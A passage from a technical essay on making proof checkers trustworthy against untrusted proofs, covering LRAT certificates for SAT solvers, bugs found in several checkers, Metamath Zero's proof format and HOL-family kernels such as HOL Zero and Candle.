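In the upper LRAT line, 5 is the number of the new clause, "1 0" is the clause x, and "1 2 0" cites clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The checker assumes that x is false and crosses out the false literals in clause 1. Exactly one literal must remain, in this case y, and the checker sets it to true. It then crosses out the false literals in clause 2, the last hint, where none may remain. If a hint fails its test, the checker rejects the proof without looking for another clause that would work.

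A RAT step needs slightly more information. If the formula contains only clauses 1 and 3, the line "5 1 0 -3 1 0" adds x. The −3 identifies clause 3 as one that contains ¬x, and the 1 after it cites the clause that produces the conflict. For RAT steps, the checker also has to scan the formula to make sure the line hasn't left out another clause containing ¬x.

At first, solvers continued to write DRAT. DRAT-trim checked the proof and converted it to LRAT, and a verified program then checked the LRAT proof, so nobody had to trust DRAT-trim. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that DRAT-trim might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, and that this would be acceptable. LRAT also removes the reason for ignoring unit deletions, because a checker that follows hints doesn't need the stack that such deletions disturbed.

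The hints make proofs larger. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) reports a proof that the prime 2³¹ − 1 is not the product of two 16-bit numbers. The proof grew from 2.8 megabytes in DRAT to 11.8 megabytes in LRAT, and the verified checker cake_lpr checked the LRAT version in seconds.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down considerably and complicate their code. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) found that it slowed the solver CaDiCaL by only 5%. The low cost makes sense, because a solver already knows which clauses it used when it learns a new one. DRAT throws this information away and the checker has to rediscover it. The total cost of producing and checking proofs, compared with solving alone, was:

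| Method | Extra time |
|---|---|
| DRAT, as in the SAT Competition | 180% |
| FRAT | 125% |
| LRAT written by the solver | 30% |

FRAT is a compromise. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2022) describes a design that lets a solver supply whatever hints are convenient and leaves a separate program to fill in the rest. The overhead of LRAT still depends on the solver. *Generating and Checking Proofs*, the manual for another solver, Varisat, describes LRAT's overhead as high.

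### Verified checkers

An LRAT checker is mostly a loop that looks up clauses and crosses out literals, so proving it correct is manageable. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did this in both Coq (now Rocq) and another proof assistant, ACL2. Their Coq theorem states that for every formula c and every proof O,

if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable.

Since O can be anything, the theorem covers proofs written by an attacker. The checkers were tested on part of the solution to the famous problem of whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This part of the proof added 68,667 clauses. The ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds, only slightly longer than DRAT-trim took to check and convert the original proof. The Coq checker took 8 minutes and 25 seconds.

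Both theorems are about source code. The correctness proof of cake_lpr extends to the machine code because its compiler, CakeML, is verified. Philipp describes a faster checker, which AI agents wrote in Rust and verified with Verus. On one thread it is as fast as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, and with eight threads it takes 0.38 times as long. It can use several threads because hints let it check each RUP step without waiting for the steps before it. It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr on proofs of up to 150 megabytes. Philipp measured these times on a laptop that was doing other work. Users of the new checker also have to trust the Rust compiler.

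The competition's current rules divide the work in the same way. According to SAT Competition's *Output Format*, solvers in the main track write a proof for one of three systems, DPR, GRAT or VeriPB. An ordinary program reads this proof, and the organisers provide verified checkers for the final verdict. The VeriPB manual from SAT Competition (2026) defines two proof languages, "augmented" and "kernel". Verified checking also works for solvers that run on many processors and exchange clauses. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces a system that checks these solvers' proofs as they run and takes less than 20% longer than unverified checking.

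### False refutations in 2026

Philipp compared the verified checkers with existing ones and found three unverified programs that accepted "proofs" for satisfiable formulas:

- The program lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepted an empty clause even if the hints led to no conflict, or if there were no hints. It "refuted" the formula made of clauses 1 and 3 above. Philipp's tests produced 229 cases of this kind. Somebody had already reported the fault and proposed a fix.
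- Version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim let a proof use a clause that is always true, such as x ∨ ¬x, as if it forced a literal.
- DRAT-trim read numbers with a leading zero as octal, so −010 became −8. Given a formula that requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, it saw x₈ and ¬x₈ and accepted the one-line proof "0".

DRAT-trim's fault shows the limit of Rebola-Pardo and Biere's theorem, though they had made an exception for low-level errors. The program misread the formula rather than the proof, and correctly refuted a different formula from the one it was given. The 2018 code already reads numbers with a C instruction that treats a leading zero as a sign of octal, so it reads −010 as −8. A precise grammar for formula files would have settled how to read such numbers. Philipp's own two checkers at first parsed files differently in six ways, which led to a single grammar for both.

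The simple format did not prevent the faults in the LRAT programs, which are errors in the checking itself. Lrat-check left out the most important test in a very short algorithm. A simple format does make it more practical to verify the checker. Philipp's two verified LRAT checkers rejected all of about 3,200 bad proofs, including proofs of satisfiable formulas. Philipp reported the unfixed bugs on 18 November 2026. Three days later, lrat-trim's maintainer had confirmed the fault, which was no longer in the development version, and the DRAT-trim report was still unanswered.

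Fuzzing a related type of certificate gave a similar result. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for proofs that accompany BPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel much as Necula's packet filters were meant to run inside a host. Its developers gave about 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to an unverified checker called BCF. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Fuzzing exposed five bugs in BCF, two of which no other method had found. Three of BCF's bugs allowed a certificate to make the kernel read through a null pointer, and a 180-byte file was enough to trigger this fault.

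### What the producer takes over

With LRAT, the search moves from the checker to the program that writes the hints. This program can be large and heavily optimized, because a wrong hint can only make the checker reject the proof. The user then loses an answer that may have been correct, which is annoying but much better than trusting a false one. Solver developers have more to get right, since a DRAT checker could often find a conflict that the solver had not recorded, while an LRAT checker does not search for one.

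Whoever checks a proof cannot leave it to the proof's producer to supply the right formula. Philipp tested Sundance, an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic and other theories as well as true-or-false variables. Input files for such solvers can add assumptions and later withdraw them, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. It therefore derived a contradiction from an assumption that no longer applied, and a verified LRAT checker accepted the proof. The checker worked correctly, because the proof did refute the formula that the checker was given. In proof-carrying code, a host that checks a proof against the wrong formula has the same problem.

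The script that calls the checker can also misread the result. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* reports that its own script searched DRAT-trim's output for "VERIFIED", which also occurs in "NOT VERIFIED". Cake_lpr returns exit status 0 even when a proof fails, so a script has to look for its exact success message. A deliberately bad proof in the test suite would catch either mistake.

Moving the work to the producer is much easier for propositional logic than for mathematics in general. A clause contains no functions to evaluate and no definitions to unfold. Even without hints, unit propagation can set each variable only once, so the size of the formula limits the work in each step. A single step in Lean or Rocq, by contrast, can require a computation too long to record. SAT proofs can also be huge, but they record steps the solver has already taken, so writing them down adds little to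 its work.

Mathematicians can still use these certificates for the parts of an argument that reduce to a finite formula. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) concerns their use in Lean. Lean's tactic `bv_decide` already uses a SAT solver for statements about fixed-width binary numbers, but Philipp notes that part of its check relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel, as `native_decide` does.

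## Metamath Zero and a proof format designed around its checker

Norman Megill designed the proof language Metamath in 1990 to make checking as simple as possible. Its proofs can concern any part of mathematics, whereas SAT certificates cover only propositional logic. The main library, set.mm, contains more than 34,000 proofs based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Mario Carneiro, who also wrote lean4lean, redesigned Metamath as Metamath Zero for proof files that may come from an attacker.

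### Substitution on a stack

According to Metamath's introduction, readers need only one rule, substitution, which replaces variables with expressions. For example, replacing a with 5 and b with 3 in a + b = b + a gives 5 + 3 = 3 + 5. Even modus ponens is an axiom stated in each library.

The checker treats formulas as strings of symbols, and a proof is a list of names of axioms and earlier theorems. These names work as instructions for a stack machine. If the named statement has no hypotheses, the checker puts it on top of the stack. Otherwise, the checker removes one entry for each hypothesis, works out which expressions the variables must stand for, and adds the conclusion with those expressions filled in. At the end, the stack must contain only the theorem being proved.

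*Why does this verify?* (Doolittle, 2022) gives a file with a three-step proof. One of its axioms, `num_zero`, states that 0 is a number. Another, `x_ne_y`, states that x ≠ y for any numbers x and y, provided they are "disjoint".

| Step | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| `num_zero` | 0 is a number |
| `num_zero` | 0 is a number; 0 is a number |
| `x_ne_y` | 0 ≠ 0 |

The last step removes both entries, sets x and y to 0 and adds 0 ≠ 0. Doolittle, who was writing a verifier, expected the disjointness condition to rule this out. But Metamath's main program correctly accepted the proof, because the condition only forbids the replacements for x and y from sharing a variable, and 0 contains no variables. The mistake is in the axiom, which is too strong.

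### The condition that is easy to get wrong

Disjointness conditions matter most for statements with "for all", written ∀. One axiom of ordinary logic is p → ∀x p, where p and x must be disjoint. If p doesn't mention x, this is harmless. Without the condition, someone could replace p with x = 0 and get

x = 0 → ∀x x = 0.

Since some number is 0, every number would be 0, including 1.

When a proof cites a theorem in which A and B must be disjoint, the checker must confirm that the replacements for A and B have no variables in common. It must also confirm that the theorem being proved declares each variable in one replacement disjoint from each variable in the other.

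An implementer can easily forget the second test. A checker that only compares the symbols will let someone replace p with y = 0 and prove y = 0 → ∀x y = 0, without the condition that x and y be disjoint. Because Metamath's variables are placeholders, a later proof can then substitute x for y and derive the false formula above. A checker with this fault still accepts every correct proof, so running it on all of set.mm would not reveal the fault.

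Experienced readers also have trouble with these conditions. In *Verifying Disjoint Variable Restrictions*, Frechette (2020) thought that a proof in set.mm broke the rule, but his reading was probably mistaken, since existing verifiers accept the library. Verifiers may also differ in how they treat a condition between two formula variables. In the 2021 discussion *On Megill's completeness theorem*, Carneiro wrote that he would prefer to treat such a condition as a syntax error, and that the verifier mmj2 had built-in assumptions that no such conditions exist.

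### Two things Metamath leaves unchecked

Because Metamath compares strings, it is safe only if a library's grammar gives every formula a single reading. Let ⊥ be a statement that is always false, and suppose a library allowed implications without parentheses:

1. ⊥→⊥→⊥ is an instance of the axiom P→(Q→P).
2. ⊥→⊥ is a theorem.
3. Line 1 is also the string "⊥→⊥" followed by "→⊥", so modus ponens gives ⊥.

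Set.mm requires the parentheses, and its grammar is unambiguous. But the checker doesn't confirm this, and no program can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous. *Models for Metamath* (2016) defines a class of "grammatical" systems, for which parsing is possible. LangSec avoids the problem by recommending deterministic grammars, which are never ambiguous.

Definitions are the other gap, because Metamath treats them as ordinary axioms. *Improved definition checking of set.mm, and df-sbc no longer an exception* (Wheeler, 2019) reproduces a faulty definition by Wolf Lammen, which makes a new symbol, BustVerifier, true exactly when x = y. The symbol contains neither x nor y, so its truth cannot depend on them, but the truth of x = y does. Lammen derived a contradiction from this. The maintainers then improved a separate program that checks definitions. Of the 17 Metamath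 verifiers Carneiro knew of, only mmj2 supported such a check.

### A specification without proofs

*Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) closes both gaps. The checker represents formulas as trees, so a missing parenthesis can't change their meaning. Definitions are separate from axioms, and every variable in a definition must be either an argument or bound by something like "for all", a requirement that BustVerifier doesn't meet.

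Metamath Zero also reverses the convention for disjointness. A Metamath author lists the pairs of variables that must be disjoint, whereas a Metamath Zero author lists the variables that a formula may contain. Carneiro calls the difference cosmetic, but forgetting an entry in Metamath makes an axiom stronger and possibly false, while in Metamath Zero it makes the axiom weaker, which is inconvenient but safe.

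The user writes a specification in a .mm0 text file, which contains axioms, definitions and the statements to be proved, but no proofs. A separate binary .mmb file contains the proofs and may add definitions and intermediate theorems, but no axioms. Carneiro estimates that removing the theorems from set.mm would leave less than 1% of its formal content, so a person could realistically read what remains.

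Carneiro's example is a public competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The organiser publishes a specification, and contestants may submit anything, including "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs". He treats the proof file as "untrusted in the strongest sense", as if it came from a possibly malicious stranger on the internet. Lean's Comparator also separates a trusted challenge from an untrusted solution, but it has to compile the solution first. The Metamath Zero checker runs as a separate program and never executes the tactics that produced the proof.

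### Inside the proof file

The binary file has five parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The sorts (kinds of object, such as formulas and numbers), the size of each table and its position |
| Term table | Operations and definitions, with the sorts of their arguments |
| Theorem table | The statements of all axioms and theorems |
| Declaration list | Every declaration in order, with the proof of each theorem |
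| Index | Names, which the checker uses only in error messages |

Like Lean's .olean files, the proof file is laid out so that the checker can use it in place. But each proof is a series of small instructions, and the checker builds every expression itself, so the file contains no finished expressions.

The checker reads the declaration list once, in order. A counter records how many entries in each table the checker has verified, and a proof may cite only those entries. A theorem is counted only after its own proof has passed, so the circular proof that the toy checker accepted would fail, provided the code correctly compares each cited entry's number with the counter.

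To prove b→a from a, the instructions first record a as a hypothesis. They build b→a and save it, use the saved copy to build a→(b→a), and cite the axiom that proves this formula. Modus ponens then gives b→a. At every citation, the file supplies both the expressions for the variables and the resulting statement, so the checker only has to confirm that they match. This avoids a search, as the hints in an LRAT proof do.

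The checker compares two expressions in a single operation, because it looks only at their addresses in memory. If a proof builds the same formula twice, the checker treats the copies as different and rejects any step that needs them to be equal. The program that writes the proof avoids this by saving each formula and reusing it.

If n is the length of the proof file and m the length of the longest theorem statement, checking takes time proportional to at most m × n. Statements are normally short, so the time is roughly proportional to the file's size. An attacker could make it grow with the square of the file's size by writing one enormous statement and citing it repeatedly, but the checker would still finish. The checker allocates memory only in response to instructions in the file, and it needed less than a megabyte for the largest proofs in set.mm.

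Carneiro's checker, mm0-c, verified a translation of set.mm in 195 milliseconds. The fastest Metamath verifier took 927 milliseconds on a similar processor, and Metamath's reference program takes about 8 seconds. He admits the comparison is unfair, because the translated file contains extra information arranged to make checking fast. The translation also left Metamath's definitions as axioms, so this test did not cover the new treatment of definitions.

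### A proof about the machine code

Carneiro wants to prove mm0-c correct as a sequence of bytes running on an Intel processor, so that nobody has to trust a compiler. The main theorem says that for every starting state k and every specification s,

if the checker is loaded in k and exits successfully on s, then s is valid.

"Valid" means that s is a well-formed specification and that all its theorems are provable. A companion theorem is that the program always stops. The proof file doesn't appear in either statement. In the model, reading any file other than the specification may return any bytes, so the theorems cover every file an attacker could write. A program that always reported failure would also satisfy them, so someone has to run the checker on real theorems and see it succeed.

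The proof needs a formal model of the processor. Carneiro's dissertation, also called *Metamath Zero*, describes one that covers about 89 of roughly 1,500 instructions and treats all others as errors. This is enough because the checker is small and uses only basic operations. According to *mm0-c*, the checker's documentation, its main part is in one C file and the individual instructions are in another. Users would still have to trust the processor, the operating system and whatever displays the specification on the screen.

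By 2019 Carneiro had stated the theorem formally and proved about 1,000 theorems of arithmetic and logic in preparation. The dissertation adds Metamath C, a programming language whose compiler is designed to produce a correctness proof along with each program. The dissertation describes the main theorem as "not yet complete" and the supporting theorems about the assembler and compiler as work in progress. According to the project's page, *Metamath Zero*, the proof was still unfinished as of July 2026. For now, mm0-c is an unverified C program.

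### Metamath Zero and the LangSec rules

Metamath Zero deliberately follows the rule that an input language should be minimal. Proofs have no loops or recursive functions. The only computation is unfolding definitions, and the proof file must spell out the unfolding. Arithmetic isn't built in either. Carneiro's library proves the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic as theorems, so the checker has no fast arithmetic code that could conflict with the definitions. To keep parsing simple, any notation in the specification file that isn't a simple prefix or infix operator must begin with a symbol of its own.

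The design breaks the rule of full recognition if the rule is taken literally. The checker carries out instructions as it reads them, so it may have processed most of a file before it finds an error near the end. Carneiro chose this single pass for speed. It does little harm, mainly because a proof checker does nothing with its results until it gives a verdict.

Metamath Zero only half meets the rule of equivalent recognizers. Carneiro has formally defined the specification format, from the characters in the file up to the meaning of "provable". He deliberately left the proof format out of that definition, and *The MMB file format*, an informal description, warns that it "has not yet stabilized". Each declaration in an MMB file contains a pointer to the next, so that programs can skip ahead or work in parallel. A checker that follows the pointers and one that reads straight through could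 end up at different places in the file, unless both confirm that the pointers are correct.

Carneiro's own accounts of the logic also differ on disjointness. The 2019 paper forbids x anywhere in the replacement for p in p → ∀x p, while the dissertation's formal rule forbids it only as a free variable. The dissertation's rule therefore allows p to be replaced by ∀x x = x, where "for all" binds x, and the paper's rule does not. Both rules are sound, but a checker that followed the paper exactly would disagree with one that followed the dissertation exactly.

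The planned theorem permits the checker to fail at any time, so the checker can reject malformed input, and a programmer has no reason to make it repair a doubtful file. Carneiro had the checker compare expressions by address for speed, but this also makes it stricter. The format has an optional instruction for unfinished proofs, which lets the checker continue as if the missing part were there. The instruction also sets a flag that makes the whole run fail, so a checker that supports the instruction but omits the flag would accept any theorem.

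### Bugs in simple checkers

In February 2026, the Hacker News user LegionMammal978 claimed to have found soundness bugs in "a couple major verifiers" for Metamath. The user blamed the small number of people who use Metamath and the even smaller number who read its verifiers closely. The comment doesn't identify the bugs, but the claim is consistent with a report from seven months earlier. It is unconfirmed whether the same person wrote both.

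*A curious bug in metamath-exe verification* (House, 2025) describes a bug in Metamath's reference program, which people rely on to check proofs. Metamath files usually store proofs in a compressed form, in which letters encode the numbers of the steps to use. The letter Z saves a result for later, as *What does Z mean in compressed proofs?* explains. Matthew House found that the program did not check whether a step number was too large to store. A 224-byte file could therefore make the program accept a proof of an arbitrary formula, assuming only that it was a formula. When House had the program print the proof, the last step cited the theorem itself. The toy checker accepted the same kind of circular proof, also because a number didn't fit.

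House had tested the file on only one Linux machine and expected its effect to depend on the operating system. This suggests that the program was reading memory outside its table of steps, which would be a weird state in Dullien's strict sense. The verifier mmj2 also lacked the overflow check, though House thought the worst result there was a disguised gap in a proof or a proof that ended early. Metamath-knife tests for overflow, and mmverify.py is written in Python, whose integers cannot overflow.

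An earlier bug involved the most basic test a Metamath checker performs, which is whether a proof supplies the statements a rule requires. In *Strange behaviour of Metamath*, Giotto (2022) wrote a rule that requires the statement "hypothesis" and a proof that supplies "axiom" instead. The reference program's verification command accepted the proof, but the program's interactive mode reported an error and mmverify.py rejected it.

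Mmverify.py has had faults too. Orendorff (2007) reported in *mmverify.py bug* that it accepted a file the reference program rejected, and that an unclosed comment sent it into an endless loop. A contributor fixed the loop in May 2022. In the same thread, a user named Glauco showed that mmverify.py did not detect when an axiom used a variable without a declared type. Glauco's own verifier, modelled on mmverify.py, had the same fault.

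This evidence doesn't show that a simple logic leads to more bugs. The commenter argues that the number of known bugs depends heavily on how many people look for them, so one can't use it to rank designs. House concluded that users who want confidence in a Metamath file need several separate verifiers. A simple logic helps because one person can write a verifier for it. But the overflow remained in the reference program, which mostly moves strings around, so even a small checker needs careful testing or a proof. Mm0-c is also written in C and also follows numbers supplied by an untrusted file, so a similar mistake can't be ruled out until Carneiro's proof is finished.

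Metamath Zero's treatment of definitions may not be settled either. Giotto (2025) argues in *A flaw in the metamath definition system?* that Metamath-like systems have a soundness problem even when their definitions are sound, and includes examples written for Metamath Zero's proof assistant.

### Getting proofs into the format

Carneiro's proof assistant, Metamath One, compiles these proof files from readable source, so nobody is expected to write them by hand. Compiling his arithmetic library took 306 milliseconds, about 150 times as long as the 2 milliseconds needed to check the result. The extra work for the producer seems worthwhile for a proof that many people will check.

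Translating proofs from other systems is harder. Even Metamath, the most similar system, lets two variables stand for the same thing, while Metamath Zero requires variables with different names to be distinct. A Metamath theorem about x and y may therefore become two theorems, one where x and y are the same and one where they differ. A theorem with three variables may become up to five, and one with ten may become up to 115,975, though Carneiro notes that almost no real theorem needs this. Proofs translated from Metamath Zero into OpenTheory, a format shared by several HOL systems, grow about thirtyfold.

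The project's page lists a translator from Metamath Zero to Lean but none in the other direction. A translator from Lean would have to express Lean's type theory as axioms and write out the computations that Lean's kernel performs, which would make the proofs larger.

A translator must also preserve the statement, for the same reason that a SAT checker needs the right formula. Carneiro faced this problem when he translated Metamath's proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers into Lean. The translated theorem was about Metamath's natural numbers, so he had to prove in Lean that they have the same structure as Lean's own before he could state the result in the usual Lean form.

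Carneiro's longer-term plan is to use Metamath Zero to verify the checkers of richer systems. Those checkers would then read their own proof files, which avoids translating every proof. The plan requires an exact description of what each checker should accept, and Rocq's guard checker still lacks one.

Metamath Zero has few users to find the remaining faults. In July 2026 the project had not published a release, though its page mentioned several verifiers written by other people. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) adds another verifier, for Carnap, a web-based system for teaching logic. This verifier is written in the programming language Zig and can run in a browser, so students could check proofs on their own computers.

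## HOL Zero and Candle, or trusting what a checker prints and how it was built

Metamath Zero's checker reads a finished proof file. The HOL family of proof assistants, which includes HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, does not need such a file. Their design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s, and relies on a programming language's type system to prevent false theorems. Users therefore have to trust that language and the text that appears on the screen.

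### Theorems that only the rules can make

In an LCF system a theorem is a value in a programming language, usually a dialect of ML. The type of theorems is abstract: any code can store a theorem or read its statement, but only the kernel's functions can create one. HOL Light, written by John Harrison, has a kernel of about 500 lines in the dialect OCaml. Five of its rules are:

| Rule | Given | Returns |
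|---|---|---|
| REFL | A term t | ⊢ t = t |
| ASSUME | A statement p | p ⊢ p |
| MK_COMB | ⊢ f = g and ⊢ x = y | ⊢ f(x) = g(y) |
| EQ_MP | ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p | ⊢ q |
| INST | A theorem, and terms for some of its variables | The theorem with those terms filled in |

The sign ⊢ marks a theorem, and anything to the left of it is an assumption. The kernel has no rule for turning an equation round, so a programmer writes a function for that, called SYM. Given ⊢ s = t, it works like this:

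1. REFL gives ⊢ s = s.
2. MK_COMB, used twice, replaces the first s with t and gives ⊢ (s = s) = (t = s).
3. EQ_MP combines the two results and gives ⊢ t = s.

If the programmer mixes up the arguments, either a kernel function raises an error or SYM returns some other true theorem. All of HOL Light's automation is built this way, so a mistake in it can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

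Such a kernel takes a sequence of function calls as input. Each call checks its arguments before it returns anything, so the kernel has already checked any theorem that other code receives. This is full recognition before processing, applied to one theorem at a time and enforced by typing. Lean's environment is supposed to give the same assurance, but Limperg's metaprogram could write an unchecked theorem into it.

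The design does badly by the standard of a minimal input language. A HOL Light proof is an OCaml program, so a stranger's proof can do anything OCaml can, including delete files. The theorem type is also only as safe as OCaml makes it. A program can relabel a value as another type without a check, much as Hanson did in Lean, or call C code that writes anywhere in memory. In older versions of OCaml, it could change a string in place, even one that named a constant in a finished theorem. An attacker can also replace the function that prints theorems without changing the kernel. Kubota, on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle, reports a talk in which the Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel criticised HOL Light for running a provably safe kernel in an unsafe environment.

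Many type theorists complain instead that an LCF system keeps no proof that somebody else could check. They favour the de Bruijn criterion, under which a proof assistant should output proofs that a small independent program can verify. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, replies in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that LCF is an alternative to this criterion and was never meant to implement it. He finds the critics a little smug, given how many tricks Coq users need to keep their proof objects small. He needs his own machine's 32 gigabytes of memory to run six automatic provers at once, not to store proofs.

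That answer is convincing for people who check their own work or a colleague's, because they can rerun the program whenever they doubt a result. It is weaker for a stranger's proof, because rerunning the program means running the stranger's code again on the same kernel. To check the proof with a different kernel, somebody first has to make the original one log its steps, which produces a proof file after all.

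### Printed theorems that read back differently

Inside the kernel a statement is a tree. The user sees a line of text, which a printing function outside the kernel has made from the tree. Suppose the system lets programs give a variable any string as its name, and take the theorem

2·x = x + x,

which is true for every number x. Now call the variable "1+1" instead of "x". The theorem is as true as before, but it prints as

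2·1+1 = 1+1+1+1,

which says that 3 equals 4.

Types can cause the same trouble without any odd names. In HOL, a variable consists of a name and a type, so a number called x and a truth value called x are different variables. There is a number x such that, for every truth value x, the number x is 0. This is true, since the number can be 0. A printer that leaves out the types writes

∃x. ∀x. x = 0.

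Anyone reading this will connect the last x with the nearest quantifier, and then it states that every number is 0.

Freek Wiedijk named this kind of fault Pollack-inconsistency in 2012, after Robert Pollack's essay on how to believe a machine-checked proof. Kubota gives Wiedijk's definition of the good property, Pollack-consistency, as a system "being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself", and mentions that he examined HOL Light, Isabelle and others. As an equation, every statement t has to satisfy

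parse(print(t)) = t.

So two different statements never print as the same text. If print(t) and print(u) are the same text, parsing that text gives both t and u, so t = u. Both examples above fail the test. In the example with the strange name, the parser would return a statement about 3 and 4 with no variable in it.

The equation is still not enough to protect a reader. If somebody changes the notation so that the printer writes True as "False" and the parser reads "False" as True, every statement survives the round trip and every user is misled. A member of the Isabelle list raised the idea of parsing "False" as "True" in a thread begun by Schmalz. Lars Noschinski replied that HOL Zero, Mark Adams's system in the HOL family, tries to stop anyone from reconfiguring the parser and printer in a way that confuses the user. This aim is stronger than the round trip, and in practice it requires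 keeping part of the notation fixed.

Adams developed HOL Zero between 2009 and 2016 and devoted a paper to the printing problem, *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (Adams, 2016). The two examples need different repairs. A printer has to mark where an irregular name begins and ends, as a database library does when it puts quotation marks around a visitor's name, and it has to show types wherever the names alone are ambiguous. The README file (Adams, *HOL Zero*) also advertises a bounty. Paying people to look for faults makes sense for a small system, because simple checkers tend to have few users and their bugs can survive for years, as Metamath's did.

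LangSec is mostly about programs that read, but it also applies to printing whenever a program or a person acts on the text. The rule of equivalent recognizers requires two readers to agree on what an input means, and printing requires the same agreement between a writer and a reader. That agreement failed when the script found "VERIFIED" inside "NOT VERIFIED", and it fails when anyone trusts the displayed statement 1 + 0 = 0 in a Lean file that has redefined addition.

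How much a mismatch matters depends on whether the check comes before or after the printing. Lean's exporter printed Hanson's malformed number as 2³², and reading that text back gave a different object. This did no harm, and even helped, because the kernel then checked the object that had been read back. In HOL Light, the kernel finishes before anything is printed, and nothing checks the text afterwards. A simple safeguard is to parse each printed theorem again, compare the result with the original and print more detail if they differ. This would catch both examples above, but not the swapped names for True and False.

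### Auditing a finished proof

The largest proof in HOL Light shows how much can depend on this last step. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was right. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how Hales then turned to formal proof. He announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 and completed it in August 2014.

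No single run of HOL Light proved the whole conjecture. The main theorem has the form

inequalities and classification ⇒ Kepler conjecture.

The inequalities took thousands of hours of processor time, so the team proved them in many separate HOL Light sessions. They proved the classification, which is a list of graphs, in Isabelle and then restated it in HOL Light as an assumption. The abstract type guarantees each theorem within the session that made it, but it doesn't guarantee that a statement stays the same when it is copied to another session or proof assistant.

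In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams uses Flyspeck to illustrate a general complaint that formalizations can contain errors of their own, but mathematicians had no accepted process for checking them and seemed not to worry much about it. He proposes rigorous, independent audits. For an LCF proof, an auditor would have to rerun everything in a clean copy of the system, list the axioms, read the definitions behind the final statement and print that statement with a printer the proof's authors could not have altered. If the proof was made in several sessions, the auditor would also have to compare the statements where the sessions join. Most of this is slow human work, but it doesn't require understanding the proof.

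A public audit of this type took place in November 2026. According to Xataka, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had appeared that perhaps nobody understood. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just published four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The statement used Mathlib's existing one-line definition, which the proof's author had not written. Dozens of people compiled the file, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched theirs byte for byte. Comparator confirmed that the file proved the right statement. All the kernels accepted the proof, with nanoda taking 28 minutes on 80 threads, and the proof used only the three standard axioms.

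The answers to the first three questions seem about as solid as one could hope for, and the short statement helps a lot. The last question is different, because a byte-for-byte rebuild shows that everyone has the same file but doesn't rule out that the file exploits a bug. Agreement among many kernels is good evidence, though in July the false Collatz disproof passed both the official kernel and nanoda by exploiting a separate bug in each. Andrew Sutherland, who did the checks at MIT, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

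### Proving a prover correct

To do better than agreement among kernels, somebody has to prove that a kernel is right. Harrison tried this for HOL Light, using HOL Light. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so he had to settle for something close. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives two results, where Con means "is consistent":

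- I ⊢ Con(HOL), where I is an additional axiom about sets
- HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − {∞}), where HOL − {∞} is HOL without the axiom that an infinite set exists

One proof shows in a stronger logic that the full logic is consistent, and the other shows in the full logic that a weaker one is consistent. Harrison argues that these proofs are useful, even though anyone who doubts HOL has no reason to believe a proof made in it, because people rarely doubt the logic itself. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming variables, and those bugs lead to a contradiction with or without an axiom of infinity.

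The theorem ∃y. y ≠ x shows how that happens. For numbers, it is true whatever x is. The INST rule lets a user replace x with any term, such as y. A careless implementation would return ∃y. y ≠ y, which is false, because the quantifier captures the new y. The kernel has to rename the bound variable first and return ∃z. z ≠ y. Metamath's disjointness conditions guard against the same error. Harrison's proof covers code close to the real implementation, so it would expose a mistake of this kind. A bug in HOL Light could still let a wrong correctness proof through, but only if it affected that particular proof.

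Harrison left out the rules for making definitions. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added them in 2014. Definitions need care because an ordinary kernel keeps a table of them, and its results depend on that table. If a user could define c as 0, clear the table and define c as 1, the theorems c = 0 and c = 1 would together give 0 = 1. Wiedijk had proposed a "stateless" HOL, in which each constant carries its own definition, so the two versions of c would be different constants. Kumar and colleagues gave stateless HOL a precise meaning for the first time and used it to explain ordinary HOL. They also produced a working kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, presents the extended result, in which the CakeML kernel "refines the inference system", meaning that any theorem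 the code returns is one that the rules allow.

A verified kernel in a safe language still leaves the system around it. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, is a copy of HOL Light that closes this gap. (Kumar is also the author of the false Collatz disproof in Lean.) A user types commands in HOL Light's variety of OCaml, and Candle compiles them with the CakeML compiler while it runs. Its main theorem is that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic, whatever the user typed. The proof is a chain:

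| Link | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Logic | Whatever the inference rules derive is true in the set-theoretic meaning of HOL |
| Kernel | The kernel's functions return only theorems that the rules derive |
| User's programs | No program can create a theorem except through the kernel's functions |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source program does |

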